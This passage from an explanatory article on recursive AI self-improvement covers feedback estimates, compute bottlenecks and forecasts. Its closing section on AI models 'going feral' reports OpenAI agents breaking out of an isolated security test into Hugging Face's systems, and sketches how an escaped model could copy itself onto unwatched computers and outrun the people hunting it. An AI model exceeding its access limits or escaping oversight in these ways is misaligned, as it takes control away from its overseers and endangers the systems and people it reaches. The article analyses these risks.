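| Third | 15.8 months | 9.1 months |
| Fifth | 20.9 months | 6.9 months |
| Tenth | 41.8 months | 3.4 months |

AI contributes to its own improvement in both columns, so "recursive self-improvement" could describe either, but improvement accelerates in only one. If the strength stayed at 1.2, efficiency would become infinite in under eight years. That is impossible, so the strength would have to fall eventually, and the acceleration might be temporary.

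Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of where AI is now. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They assumed that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year, so that a given percentage increase in research inputs improves algorithmic efficiency by the same percentage. The index rises by about 6.5 points when training computing grows 2.7-fold, and they assumed that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. On these assumptions, the feedback sustains itself if one extra point on the index makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

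Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a compound gain of 9% a point, short of 15%, which would have required a more than ninefold gain.

The authors think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, which comes to only 2% to 4% a point. The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate the authors list has algorithms improving tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. Anthropic's 9% would then be above it, though METR's figures would still be too low. So the loop probably isn't self-sustaining yet, but the margin depends on numbers that nobody outside the companies can check. The 9% is also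 an average over more than a year, and the authors think the effect has been growing. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

### What could hold it back

A shortage of chips could stop the acceleration. Researchers need chips to test ideas, and some improvements in algorithms help only in very large training runs. The paper considers an extreme case in which better algorithms eventually have no effect without more computing power. Money from earlier models can buy more chips, but data centres also need land, power and local consent. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

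Uneven progress could also stop it, just as faster coding has sped up only part of a software engineer's job. Once AI has made one step of training almost free, improving that step further barely changes the total cost. Some steps can also improve only so much. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can improve by at most a factor of two.

The acceleration might be real but narrow. AI could become extremely good at tasks that can be checked automatically, such as speeding up code, without getting much better at work that is harder to judge. Narayanan forecasts that AI will take decades to change the economy, but he makes an exception for recursive self-improvement. If the acceleration stayed narrow, it could bring remarkable results in mathematics and software while most offices changed about as slowly as he expects. It might not stay narrow, though, because an AI system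 that was good only at research could discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

Forecasts about AI systems building AI systems disagree less than they seem to, because they concern different events. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In an August 2025 METR study, experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that growth in effective computing (computing multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. A system could build its successor without any such speed-up, as it would with a feedback strength of 0.8. The METR forecasts also predate most of the recent growth in coding agents. The AI Futures Project puts recursive self-improvement two to ten years away, a range that includes OpenAI's target of an automated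 AI researcher by March 2028.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on the dangers of the acceleration at about the same time as the company published its figures. He asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules.

### Whether models could go feral

A domestic animal goes feral when it escapes human control and breeds on its own. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power would be a grave danger.

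In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay isolated during a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents exceeded the limits set for them, but that did not make them feral, because ferality depends on who controls reproduction. A dog that bites a stranger is still a domestic animal if its owner decides whether it breeds. OpenAI responded as an owner would, by pausing reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release while it strengthened its controls.

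The incident does weaken the comparison with breeding in another way, because breeders can select against biting only if they find out about it, and OpenAI warns that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. OpenAI also says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. A company can decide which models to build without understanding them well enough to choose their traits.

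To evolve, an escaped model would have to make altered copies of itself, by retraining them or rewriting their harness, and run them on computers whose owners hadn't noticed or didn't mind. Exact copies don't vary, which is why most computer viruses spread without evolving. Attempts to remove an evolving model could make the problem worse. Müller and his co-authors compare this to antibiotics, which kill the weaker bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply.

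Boudry thinks self-replicating AI will probably get loose one day, either by accident or because somebody releases it. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems helping to hunt the feral ones. A reader of his essay suggested that escaped models might keep much of their training, just as feral dogs still tend to lick people more often than they bite.

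The one exception he sees is a rogue system that improves itself too fast for defenders ever to catch up. He considers this very unlikely, because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But parasites can't redesign themselves, so the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues is a better guide. The system would have to get the feedback above 1 and keep it there using only the chips it could steal or rent, while the companies hunting it had far more.
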